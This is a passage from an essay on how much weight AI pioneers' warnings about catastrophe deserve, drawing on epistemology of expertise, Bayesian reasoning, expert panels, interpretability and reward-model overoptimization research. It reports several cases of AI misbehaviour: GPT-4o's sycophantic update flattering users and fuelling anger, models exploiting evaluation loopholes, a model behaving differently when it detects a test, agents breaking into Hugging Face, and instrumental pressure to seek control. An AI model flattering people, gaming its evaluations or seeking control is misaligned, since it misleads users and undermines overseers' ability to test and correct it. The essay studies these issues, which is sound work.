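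When the interviewer asked what he thought about the risks, he said that he didn't usually tell people, explaining, "My authority is not well-calibrated." Few creators have been as modest, but in the same interview he made a confident forecast when he said that the idea that AI will kill everyone and the idea that it will cure everything are both incorrect.

Cho is himself a creator of AI methods, so anyone who stops deferring to creators on his word is still deferring to one. His objection has to be judged on his argument about how science works, which is strong. That argument is much weaker as evidence that extinction is unlikely, because a field with thousands of contributors can also produce something dangerous.

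### How the argument changed sides

Before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, sceptics often used credentials against people who worried about AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander recalls that around 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in the risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, sceptics replied instead that no real experts in the field were.

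Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) is a typical example. Its author, Ramez Naam, pointed out that none of the three famous men was an AI researcher, then quoted several people who were. One of them, LeCun, said of those who feared that an AI would remove its own safeguards, "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists."

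Alexander answered with a list of AI researchers who had taken the risk seriously. It included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Richard Sutton, who discovered one of the most important methods in reinforcement learning; Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF; and Schmidhuber, who had called Russell's concerns reasonable. So the claim that no real experts were worried was false even in 2015, but sceptics could still find plenty of eminent researchers who weren't worried.

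Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016, in an article whose subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity. His main target was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni hadn't asked the people he surveyed about a threat. His only question was when AI would become superintelligent, and 67.5 per cent of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the respondents weren't worried. Russell had chosen that answer himself and was very worried.

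Bostrom, by contrast, had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell therefore won the argument about the survey. They also said that Bostrom's case didn't depend on when AI researchers expected a breakthrough. But they accepted that AI researchers were the people who should really know, and claimed that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked them. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his article offered unique data.

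The objection was still common enough in 2021 for Yampolskiy to list two versions of it. The first was that many safety researchers don't write code. He replied that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons. The second was that most AI researchers aren't worried. He replied that this misrepresented their views and that facts don't depend on a vote. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article, which defines denial of AI risk as contradicting a scientific consensus. If facts don't depend on a vote, agreement among safety researchers can't settle the matter either.

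Critics could no longer dismiss warnings about AI as the views of outsiders once Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement in 2023. They now said that building AI was the wrong qualification for judging its risks, or that the public revered scientists too much. People who had argued that outsiders could judge the risk perfectly well now had a statement with two prominent insiders at the top.

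The people involved were not necessarily inconsistent, since Etzioni and LeCun made the earlier objection and Whittaker and Cho made the later one. LeCun could even accept both, because building AI might be necessary but not sufficient for judging its risks. Still, readers who find the "wrong experts" argument persuasive can ask themselves whether they would have accepted it in 2015, when it would have counted against the sceptics.

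### If everyone is trespassing

One reply to the argument is that there is no field to trespass on. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* is about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, and its title suggests that some experts claim authority over subjects that aren't theirs. Researchers haven't agreed on what AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad conception that includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy that researchers have often treated as marginal. On this conception, Gebru and Yampolskiy are in the same field, so neither can dismiss the other as an outsider.

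Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took a more radical view. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he thought it futile to study the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as versatile as a person) before anyone understood what it would be. He compared this to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. But he was also one of the experts Marginal Revolution quoted, and there he called predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". It is hard to see how he could rule out that danger if nobody knew enough to work on the safety of such systems.

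Ballantyne's account still applies when a question belongs to no single discipline. The less any one field can answer it, the more reason everyone has to be modest. But being less confident in an opinion is different from adopting the opposite one. Hinton should be tentative about his 10 per cent figure, and by his own account he is. LeCun has called the fear "preposterous" and, as TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports, likened it to an "apocalyptic cult". He answers the same hybridized question more confidently, so Ballantyne's advice counts more heavily against his answer.

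LeCun could object that an outlandish claim deserves almost no belief until someone supports it, and that rejecting one takes no special knowledge. That would be right if nobody had offered any support, but people from several fields have offered arguments. Someone who says that all of them fail needs to know as much about those fields as someone who says that one succeeds.

A rule that disqualifies Hinton because he only studied neural networks also disqualifies LeCun. A reader who applies it loses two famous opinions but still has the arguments, and she has no new reason to think anyone is safer or less safe. The rule works better when applied to separate claims than to people. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun argues that AI systems won't want power unless somebody builds the desire in, and that only extremely careless engineers would leave out obvious safeguards. LeCun's expertise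 is close to the question of what a network comes to pursue in training, but not to the question of how careful engineers will be when their employer is racing a competitor. Hinton has no better claim to know the answer to the second question.

Ballantyne's advice never to trespass alone suggests looking for warnings and reassurances that people from different fields have written together. Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell, a computer scientist, wrote their reply to Etzioni this way. But Ballantyne also asks how a trespasser can tell whether her collaborator represents the other field well, and a collaborator who already shares her conclusion is a weak check on it.

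## The case that creators' warnings are evidence but not authority

People who take the middle position on AI's creators think Hinton's belief that AI is dangerous should change a listener's mind to some extent. How far depends on what else the listener knows, such as whether she has already read his arguments and whether she is hearing from him only because he is worried. They treat his warning much as a homeowner should treat a plumber's remark that the wiring looks dangerous. Wiring isn't the plumber's trade, but she has seen inside many walls, so the owner shouldn't ignore her remark, though he shouldn't rewire the house on her word alone.

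### Authorities and advisers

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of the book, sets out two of Zagzebski's conditions for authority. One is preemption itself, which means that the authority's belief replaces the follower's own reasons. The other is that the follower's reason for adopting the belief doesn't depend on what the belief is. If Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, someone who treated him as an authority would have had just as much reason to believe that. Sensible people do treat thermometers this way, and Zagzebski counts thermometers as authorities. They accept a reading of 39 degrees instead of averaging it with their own guess.

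Joseph Raz made the main argument for preemption in his work on political authority, and Lackey (2018) quotes it at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Raz argues that if an adviser is wrong less often than his listener on some range of questions, she would do better to follow him every time. If she only leans towards his view, she still makes mistakes at her own higher rate whenever she overrules him. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which rats and people guess which of two lights will flash. When the green light flashes 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green only about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

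Lackey thinks nobody should treat an expert as the rats treat the green light. A listener could match the rats' score without giving up her own reasons, as long as she let the expert's opinion outweigh them. She could beat it by following the expert except when she knew he was wrong. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the instruction looks absurd only to someone who compares it with everything else she knows, and that making that comparison is just weighing evidence.

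Preemption also doesn't help when authorities disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, because a follower who has set her own evidence aside has no basis for choosing between them. If her authority turns out to be wrong, she may have no evidence of her own to fall back on, since she had no reason to collect any. Anyone who had deferred completely to Hinton's first opinion of backpropagation would have given up on the method.

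*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises the problem that preemption can leave even a listener who agrees with the authority worse off. A safety researcher who had spent years working out why AI might be dangerous would have to replace all her reasons with the single reason that Hinton thinks so too. The philosopher Sarah Wright has defended preemption in certain kinds of cases, but Lackey rejects that as well in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016).

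Lackey thinks people should always weigh an expert's testimony with their other evidence, and she calls an expert used in this way an adviser. Courts already treat experts as advisers. Each side calls its own, and the jury decides. An adviser has to be able to explain her opinion. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him that he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but she can't answer questions about it, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't have stated it flatly.

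By this standard, Hinton is a better adviser on how AI could do harm than on how likely it is to do so. A listener can investigate the routes to extinction he described to Derbyshire, but she can't do much to investigate the gut feeling behind his 10 per cent figure.

The philosopher John Hardwig has argued that laypeople often can't weigh what an expert tells them, so their trust has to be blind. Lackey answers that a listener who understands nothing about gunshot residue may still have plenty of evidence that a forensic scientist is reliable. The listener can then reasonably let the scientist's word settle the matter. This answer works for gunshot residue because others can test forensic scientists on samples of known origin. Nobody can test a forecaster of human extinction that way, so a layperson has much less reason to let the forecaster's word settle the matter.

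### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence they could use: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what other experts think of their competence.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes tell who is doing better in a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. In 2023 the journalist Harry Lambert asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position, and Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes the reply. Hinton said that LeCun thinks the danger is rubbish, and that it all depends on whether ChatGPT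 understands what it is saying. LeCun believes understanding the world requires acting on it physically. Hinton thought this "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes.

Hinton's answer is good, and a layperson can follow it. But Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are an unreliable sign of expertise. Hinton can also win this exchange without showing that AI is likely to kill anyone, because a machine could understand every word it produced and still be harmless.

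Counting experts is less useful than it looks. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he was more likely to agree with the first when the first was right than when he was wrong. That could be so if the second expert reached his view independently or checked the first expert's reasons for errors.

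Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised Hinton's approach to AI. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he says that the two of them aren't known for getting along and still differ on technical details, but now agree that there is serious risk. His agreement is stronger evidence than the same statement from one of Hinton's admirers would be.

Prizes and academic posts show what other experts think of someone. Goldman assumes that a credential certifies mastery of a field's methods and accepted facts. Hinton's prizes certify his mastery of neural networks. Nobody could award a comparable prize for predicting AI catastrophes, because that subject has hardly any accepted facts or tested methods.

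To show that interests can bias research, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Huang's interest in selling chips is therefore a fair reason to discount his reassurances. But Goldman adds that whole research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract money. Safety researchers also need funding, so this concern could apply to them too.

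Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Anyone in Santa Fe that day will see whether it happens, and will then know which astronomers to believe next time. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way before it is too late.

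*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing experts' reliability won't dependably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts judging under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance. If that is true of AI catastrophe, a creator's opinion should barely change anyone's view. People who hold the middle position therefore have to say how much evidence a creator's warning provides.

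### How far three opinions should move a listener

Bayes' rule shows what the answer depends on. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how reliable the pioneers are on this question.

A listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that two pioneers are alarmed and one isn't, as with the three Turing Award winners. She thinks a pioneer would have a 75 per cent chance of being alarmed if a catastrophe were coming and a 25 per cent chance if it weren't. Each alarmed pioneer then multiplies her odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and each unworried one divides them by 3:

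odds = 1/19 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3/19

Her new estimate is 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

This assumes that the pioneers formed their opinions independently. Goldman works out what happens if they didn't. When experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the listener should multiply her odds by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false) × P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

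The second fraction is what Y's opinion adds for someone who already knows X's. Suppose that both alarmed pioneers rely on the same evidence, and that Y would have found it just as persuasive if it were misleading. The second fraction is then 1, so the two of them count once:

odds = 1/19 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/19

The listener is back at 5 per cent. If Y did some checking of his own and the fraction is 1.5, she ends up at about 7 per cent.

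So she learns more from how each pioneer came to be alarmed than from how many are alarmed. Hinton and Bengio have worked in the same small field for decades and have seen much of the same evidence, so she shouldn't count them as two fully independent witnesses. But Bengio is capable of finding a flaw in Hinton's reasoning, so she shouldn't treat him as Hinton's follower either. With these invented multipliers, her estimate should fall between 5 and 14 per cent. If she agrees with Mizrahi, every multiplier is close to 1 and her estimate stays near 5 per cent no matter who is alarmed.

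News coverage can distort the calculation. Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, noted that after Hinton left Google, newspapers and television channels kept interviewing him and echoing his worrying statements. If the press covered only alarmed pioneers, the listener would hear about two of the three. If she treated those two as independent and didn't allow for the missing one, she would reach odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32 per cent.

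The error grows with the number of pioneers. If there were 20, of whom ten were alarmed and ten weren't, their opinions would cancel out and she should stay at 5 per cent. But if she heard only from the ten who were alarmed, she would multiply her odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total, and become more than 99.9 per cent certain of catastrophe. She would learn almost nothing from a headline that an AI pioneer is worried, because even if no catastrophe were coming, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent pioneers was worried.

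She can protect herself by deciding whose opinions to count before she knows what they think. The three Turing Award winners are a reasonable choice, since their views on extinction played no part in the award. Journalists have also reported LeCun's and Huang's dismissals widely, so the actual distortion is probably much smaller than in these examples.

### What Hinton's worry tells an outsider

In October 2024, just after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, a LessWrong user asked the forum, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction. Hinton and LeCun had barely changed the user's own mind. The user suspected that people brought Hinton up because he impressed the public and elites, which would explain why activists cared about him more than researchers did.

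Several replies supported a more limited use of Hinton's opinion. One commenter thought his concern was evidence that worrying about extinction "isn't silly" rather than evidence that it is correct. The commenter described Hinton as very smart, technically knowledgeable and seemingly otherwise sane, with no obvious personal stake in frightening people, though he probably owns some Google shares. His concern therefore makes it hard to dismiss everyone who worries about AI as a fool or a salesman. Another commenter wrote that his worry mattered only because it trivially refuted the claim that no serious people in the field were concerned. A third called him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admitted that this wasn't a very rational argument, but said that dismissing an idea because of its low status was even less rational.

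Showing that a worry is "not silly" takes less evidence than showing that it is "correct". One able, well-informed person who holds the worry after thinking about it is nearly enough to show that it isn't silly. LeCun's disagreement hardly weakens that evidence, because able people often disagree about serious questions. But it does weaken the case that the worry is correct, as the division by 3 shows. Even the claim that the worry isn't silly is not certain. Pauling was as eminent as Hinton, and he believed vitamin C was a good treatment for cancer when it wasn't.

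One commenter in the discussion replied that Hinton's worry was a reasonably clear signal for outsiders, but shouldn't much affect someone who already has a sophisticated model of the situation. Bayes' rule supports this. When an outsider learns that Hinton is alarmed, she learns that there are arguments good enough to alarm him. Someone who has studied those arguments has already taken them into account, so she learns only that he finds them convincing. His alarm might multiply the outsider's odds by 3, raising her estimate of the risk from 5 to 14 per cent, but multiply the informed reader's odds by only 1.2, raising her estimate from 5 to 6 per cent.

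The gap would be smaller if Hinton had evidence that he hadn't made public. One commenter wondered whether he had seen more dangerous models in private at Google. That was reasonable in 2023, but he left the company that year, and developers have since released far more capable models that anyone can try. The same commenter argued that expert opinion matters because how AI risks emerge is at root a highly technical question. But Ballantyne would call it a hybridized question, because only part of it is technical.

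These opinions come from a few users of a forum where many people were already worried about AI, so they don't show how the wider public responds to Hinton. They are more interesting because the commenters gave his authority so little weight, although most of them were on his side. One recalled him telling METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that he didn't plan to do safety research. By this account, he appeared in the media because he thought he could help most that way, and because he liked seeing himself on television.

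### Panels in place of pioneers

Governments can apply the middle position by asking a panel of experts to assess and publish the evidence, so that nobody has to rely on one famous scientist. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that experience with problems such as climate change shows that a shared, science-based understanding of the facts is a valuable first step towards acting together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second edition of a series that began after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, but a separate team of more than 30 people writes the text and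 has full discretion over it. Outside specialists review early drafts. The panel then reviews a consolidated draft, along with a group of senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society.

The UK government commissioned the series and set out its procedures in a notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The writers should try to reach consensus, but they should also acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. If differences remain, they can record dissenting views. The people involved do disagree. The senior advisers include Hinton, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, who have both criticised how other people frame the dangers of AI.

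The series still relies partly on the authority of creators. Bengio chairs it and has ultimate responsibility for it, and the UK government introduces him as a Turing Award winner. LeCun isn't among the senior advisers, though Meta was one of the companies that reviewed the draft. But unlike Hinton's gut feeling, the series cites studies that a reader who distrusts Bengio can look up.

The United Nations has its own panel, whose members serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. It then appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Leila Minkara, of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, writes that they come from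 universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will serve until February 2029. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* adds that appointments must be balanced by gender and geography and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. They publish an annual report and answer questions from the General Assembly's members up to twice a year.

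Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed barring anyone with direct ties to industry or government from joining. It also wanted open nominations, with the UN Secretary-General listing candidates for an advisory council to approve. The General Assembly chose to have members disclose their interests rather than exclude people with such ties. This lets in people who know what companies are building, but leaves readers to judge whether those people's interests have affected their conclusions.

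Critics can object that panels dilute early warnings. The first people to notice a danger are usually a minority, and a document that dozens of experts and governments have reviewed tends towards what most of them can accept. If nine members of a ten-person panel put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and the tenth, who has noticed something the others missed, puts it at 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent. Publishing only the median would erase the warning, while the average, about 6 per cent, would preserve a little of it.

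Publishing the whole range of views and the dissenter's reasons would avoid this, and the procedures for the Safety Report allow for something like it. A panel also doesn't stop anyone from speaking publicly. Hinton advises the Safety Report and still gives interviews. Most lone warnings are mistaken, too, and a policymaker who acted on all of them would waste a great deal of money and do some harm. The Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

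There is also some evidence that a panel can warn people in time. In a February 2026 report that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues hadn't predicted that attack, but they had identified a closely related weakness in testing.

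The objection is stronger about speed. An annual report can be months old when a new danger appears, and someone who notices a danger just after publication shouldn't wait for the next edition to tell anyone. Governments with a panel will still need to hear from individuals between reports, and can ask the panel to check those individuals' warnings.

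## Does knowing the method reveal how finished systems behave?

The case for giving creators special authority assumes that people who understand how networks learn can predict better than others what the networks will end up doing. A similar assumption is true of many machines. A clockmaker can predict where the hands will be at noon because he chose every gear. But the creators of backpropagation and RLHF didn't choose ChatGPT's weights, which were set by training.

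### What the learning rule leaves open

Training the network with two weights on a target of 2 produced weights whose product was about 2. If the programmer changes the target to −2 but keeps the same learning rule, starting weights and step size, training produces weights whose product is about −2, and the network does the opposite of what it did before. Someone who knew the procedure perfectly but hadn't seen the target couldn't predict which network training would produce.

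Seeing the training data isn't enough to predict how a finished system will behave either. Suppose two larger networks learn from two examples, that 1 should give 2 and that 2 should give 4. One might learn to double its input, and the other to compute x² − x + 2, which also turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. Both have a loss of zero, so backpropagation makes no further changes to either. But given a 3, the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 8. A language model is constrained by vastly more data, but it is also used in situations unlike anything in that data, including the ones that worry people most.

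Hinton agrees. When Scott Pelley of CBS News objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". He said the resulting networks are so complicated that nobody really understands how they work. A biologist in 1860 who fully understood natural selection could have predicted that animals would mostly have traits that help them leave descendants, but she couldn't have deduced the octopus. Someone who knows a learning method can likewise say what training pushes a network towards, but has to examine the network to find out what it does.

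At a panel held by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called AI an engineering science, because researchers have to build a system before they can take it apart. He wanted about a hundred times more research on what goes on inside AI systems.

That research, called interpretability, has made progress since. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation in one of the company's Claude models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see an internal step for Texas before the answer, Austin. When they replaced Texas with California at that step, the answer became Sacramento. Later that year, Anthropic reported that another Claude model had internal signals marking a situation as a probable test, and that suppressing them made the model misbehave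 more often in some cases. But the researchers behind the Dallas example said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Researchers can identify some of a network's concepts and steps, but they can't yet use these findings to predict how it will behave in circumstances nobody has tried. In 2026, developers still judged whether a model was safe to release mainly by testing what it did. Anyone with the tools and access to a model's weights can study its internals this way, including people who had no part in inventing backpropagation.

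### Hinton's argument from the method

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is the best evidence that knowing a method can still reveal something important. In a May interview, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Many people changed their minds that year because chatbots had impressed them, but Hinton also had an argument based on how networks learn.

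Hinton (2023) began the abstract for his MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, by comparing digital computers with hardware built more like a brain. Any number of digital computers can run exactly the same network. Brain-like hardware could use far less power, but what it learned would depend on the quirks of its own circuits and be lost when they failed. A younger machine could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies of a network can pool what they learn much faster by averaging their weight changes.

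The averaging works because gradient descent on the average loss over two examples changes each weight by the average of the changes each example would produce alone. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, and one copy's example would raise a certain weight by 0.3 while the other's would lower it by 0.1. After averaging, both copies raise it by 0.1, exactly as a single network trained on both examples would. The copies are identical again, and each has learned from an example it never saw. (If they train for many steps before averaging, the match with a single network is only approximate.) Two people can't do this, because no connection in one brain corresponds to a particular connection in the other.

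The other half of the argument compares backpropagation with the brain. Hinton told the New Statesman that ChatGPT had roughly one trillion connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, and he thinks it uses at least ten trillion to store knowledge. Yet he believes chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. If they fit more knowledge into fewer connections, backpropagation may be a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses. At the CBMM panel he called this an epiphany. For 50 years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, and he no longer really believed it.

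The part about sharing is a strong argument about capability because it follows from the method and the hardware, however well today's chatbots perform. The comparison with the brain is weaker. Chatbots have trained on far more text than anyone could read, which may explain how much they know even if their learning rule is no better than the brain's. The comparison also assumes that a weight and a connection in the brain can hold similar amounts of knowledge, and nobody knows what rule the brain learns by. Hinton replied to the point about data that when a large trained model and an MIT undergraduate both face a new task, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller than people used to think. He may be right, but people found that out by testing trained models.

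The timing of his change of mind also supports this. Digital copies could have averaged their weight changes in 1986, and Hinton had known about backpropagation for some forty years before he drew his conclusion. For most of that time, he told an audience in Cambridge, he had believed that following a gradient in a computer couldn't surpass what evolution had produced. By 2023 the trained models had changed, though the method had not. Knowing the method helped him explain what the new models could do and gave him reasons to expect more, but it hadn't let him foresee them.

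Hinton wrote that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it. The danger therefore depends on the system's motives, and the ability to pool weight changes doesn't explain why it would want control. His abstract draws only one inference about motives from the nature of digital systems, and it is reassuring. He thinks they should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve.

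Harry Lambert, writing for the New Statesman, suggested to Hinton that he was crediting AI models with motives nobody knew they had. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing systems are unknown, if they have any. But he thought AI systems would seek more control because it would help them achieve whatever goals people set. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals will have reason to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The argument is serious, but it concerns agents with goals in general and would apply just as well to systems trained in other ways. Safety researchers who had not invented any training method were making it long before 2023.

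A reader can accept everything Hinton infers from the method and still assign almost any probability to catastrophe. Hinton seems to recognize this. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls people crazy if they are sure either that all will be well or that AI will take over.

### How hard is too hard?

With RLHF, knowing the method is more likely to reveal how the finished system behaves, because people could foresee the method's main weakness. According to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Anybody who understands RLHF can therefore predict that training too hard against the reward model will make the answers worse, but the prediction isn't much use until someone finds out how much training is too much.

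Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion weights play the part of the humans. They called its scores the gold scores and treated them as the truth. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers, producing 100,000 choices, a tenth of which the researchers kept back for checking.
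2. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict these choices. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by having the language model write n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, which is called best-of-n.
4. They checked what happened to the gold score.

The gold score rose for a while and then fell, even as the optimisation pushed the proxy score higher. For best-of-n, the researchers found that the gold score R followed

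R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. (It is the square root of the average of ln(p_new / p_start), the quantity that the usual drift penalty limits.) The number α reflects how much good the optimisation does at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the answers are no better than they were at the start. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in it, R = d(α − β log d).

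Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 before they ran that experiment. The predictions were accurate, so the formula is useful. But they had to test several formulas against the data to find it, and then measure its coefficients, α and β.

Several results also differed from what someone might have expected from the method. The gold score fell, whereas under the simplest theory of a flawed proxy, its rise should only have slowed. That theory treats the proxy as the true score plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score, half of every gain in the proxy is real. If it varies more, the real share is smaller but never negative. The gold score also peaked at almost the same distance for a larger language model, although the researchers had thought that such a model might exploit the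 proxy's mistakes much sooner. In their experiments, the explicit drift penalty worked no better than stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

John Schulman, one of the three, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, so few people could have understood it better. The algorithm has a built-in limit on how much the model changes at each step, which seemed to preserve the gold score better than the explicit penalty did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote that they "do not know why".

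Unlike people, the gold model never contradicts itself, so the exact numbers don't carry over to human judges. But the curve's shape has appeared in other work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar formula fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a result the paper describes as somewhat surprising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons.

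People who had no part in creating RLHF have also catalogued its weaknesses. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted them by whether they come from the human judges, the reward model or the trained policy. They also separated problems that a better version of RLHF might solve from those that need another approach, such as judges' inability to reliably assess work that is too difficult for them. None of the 32 authors had co-written the 2017 paper. But outsiders lacked access, and Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had not generally released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

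### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI learned that its reward signals had revealed little about how an updated model would behave. On the 24th and 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

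OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had chosen all these signals and knew that people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. They had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they didn't foresee the combined effect of the changes.

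Their tests didn't reveal the problem either. The standard evaluations generally looked good, users who tried the new version liked it, and nobody had built a release test for sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because the test results were positive. It later called that the wrong decision.

The testers' unease gives some support to Hinton's defenders, who say that experienced people can sense things they can't prove. But the testers noticed the problem by spending time with the finished model. An inventor of RLHF who hadn't tried the update would have had nothing to base such a hunch on. The hunch is also famous only because it was right, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

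### Christiano and Habryka on what RLHF did to the world

The creator of a method might know more about its effects on the world so far than about what the next model will do. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his record on RLHF and his reasons for working on it in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had wanted to show that it could be done, so that people would move on to the harder problems that RLHF leaves unsolved.

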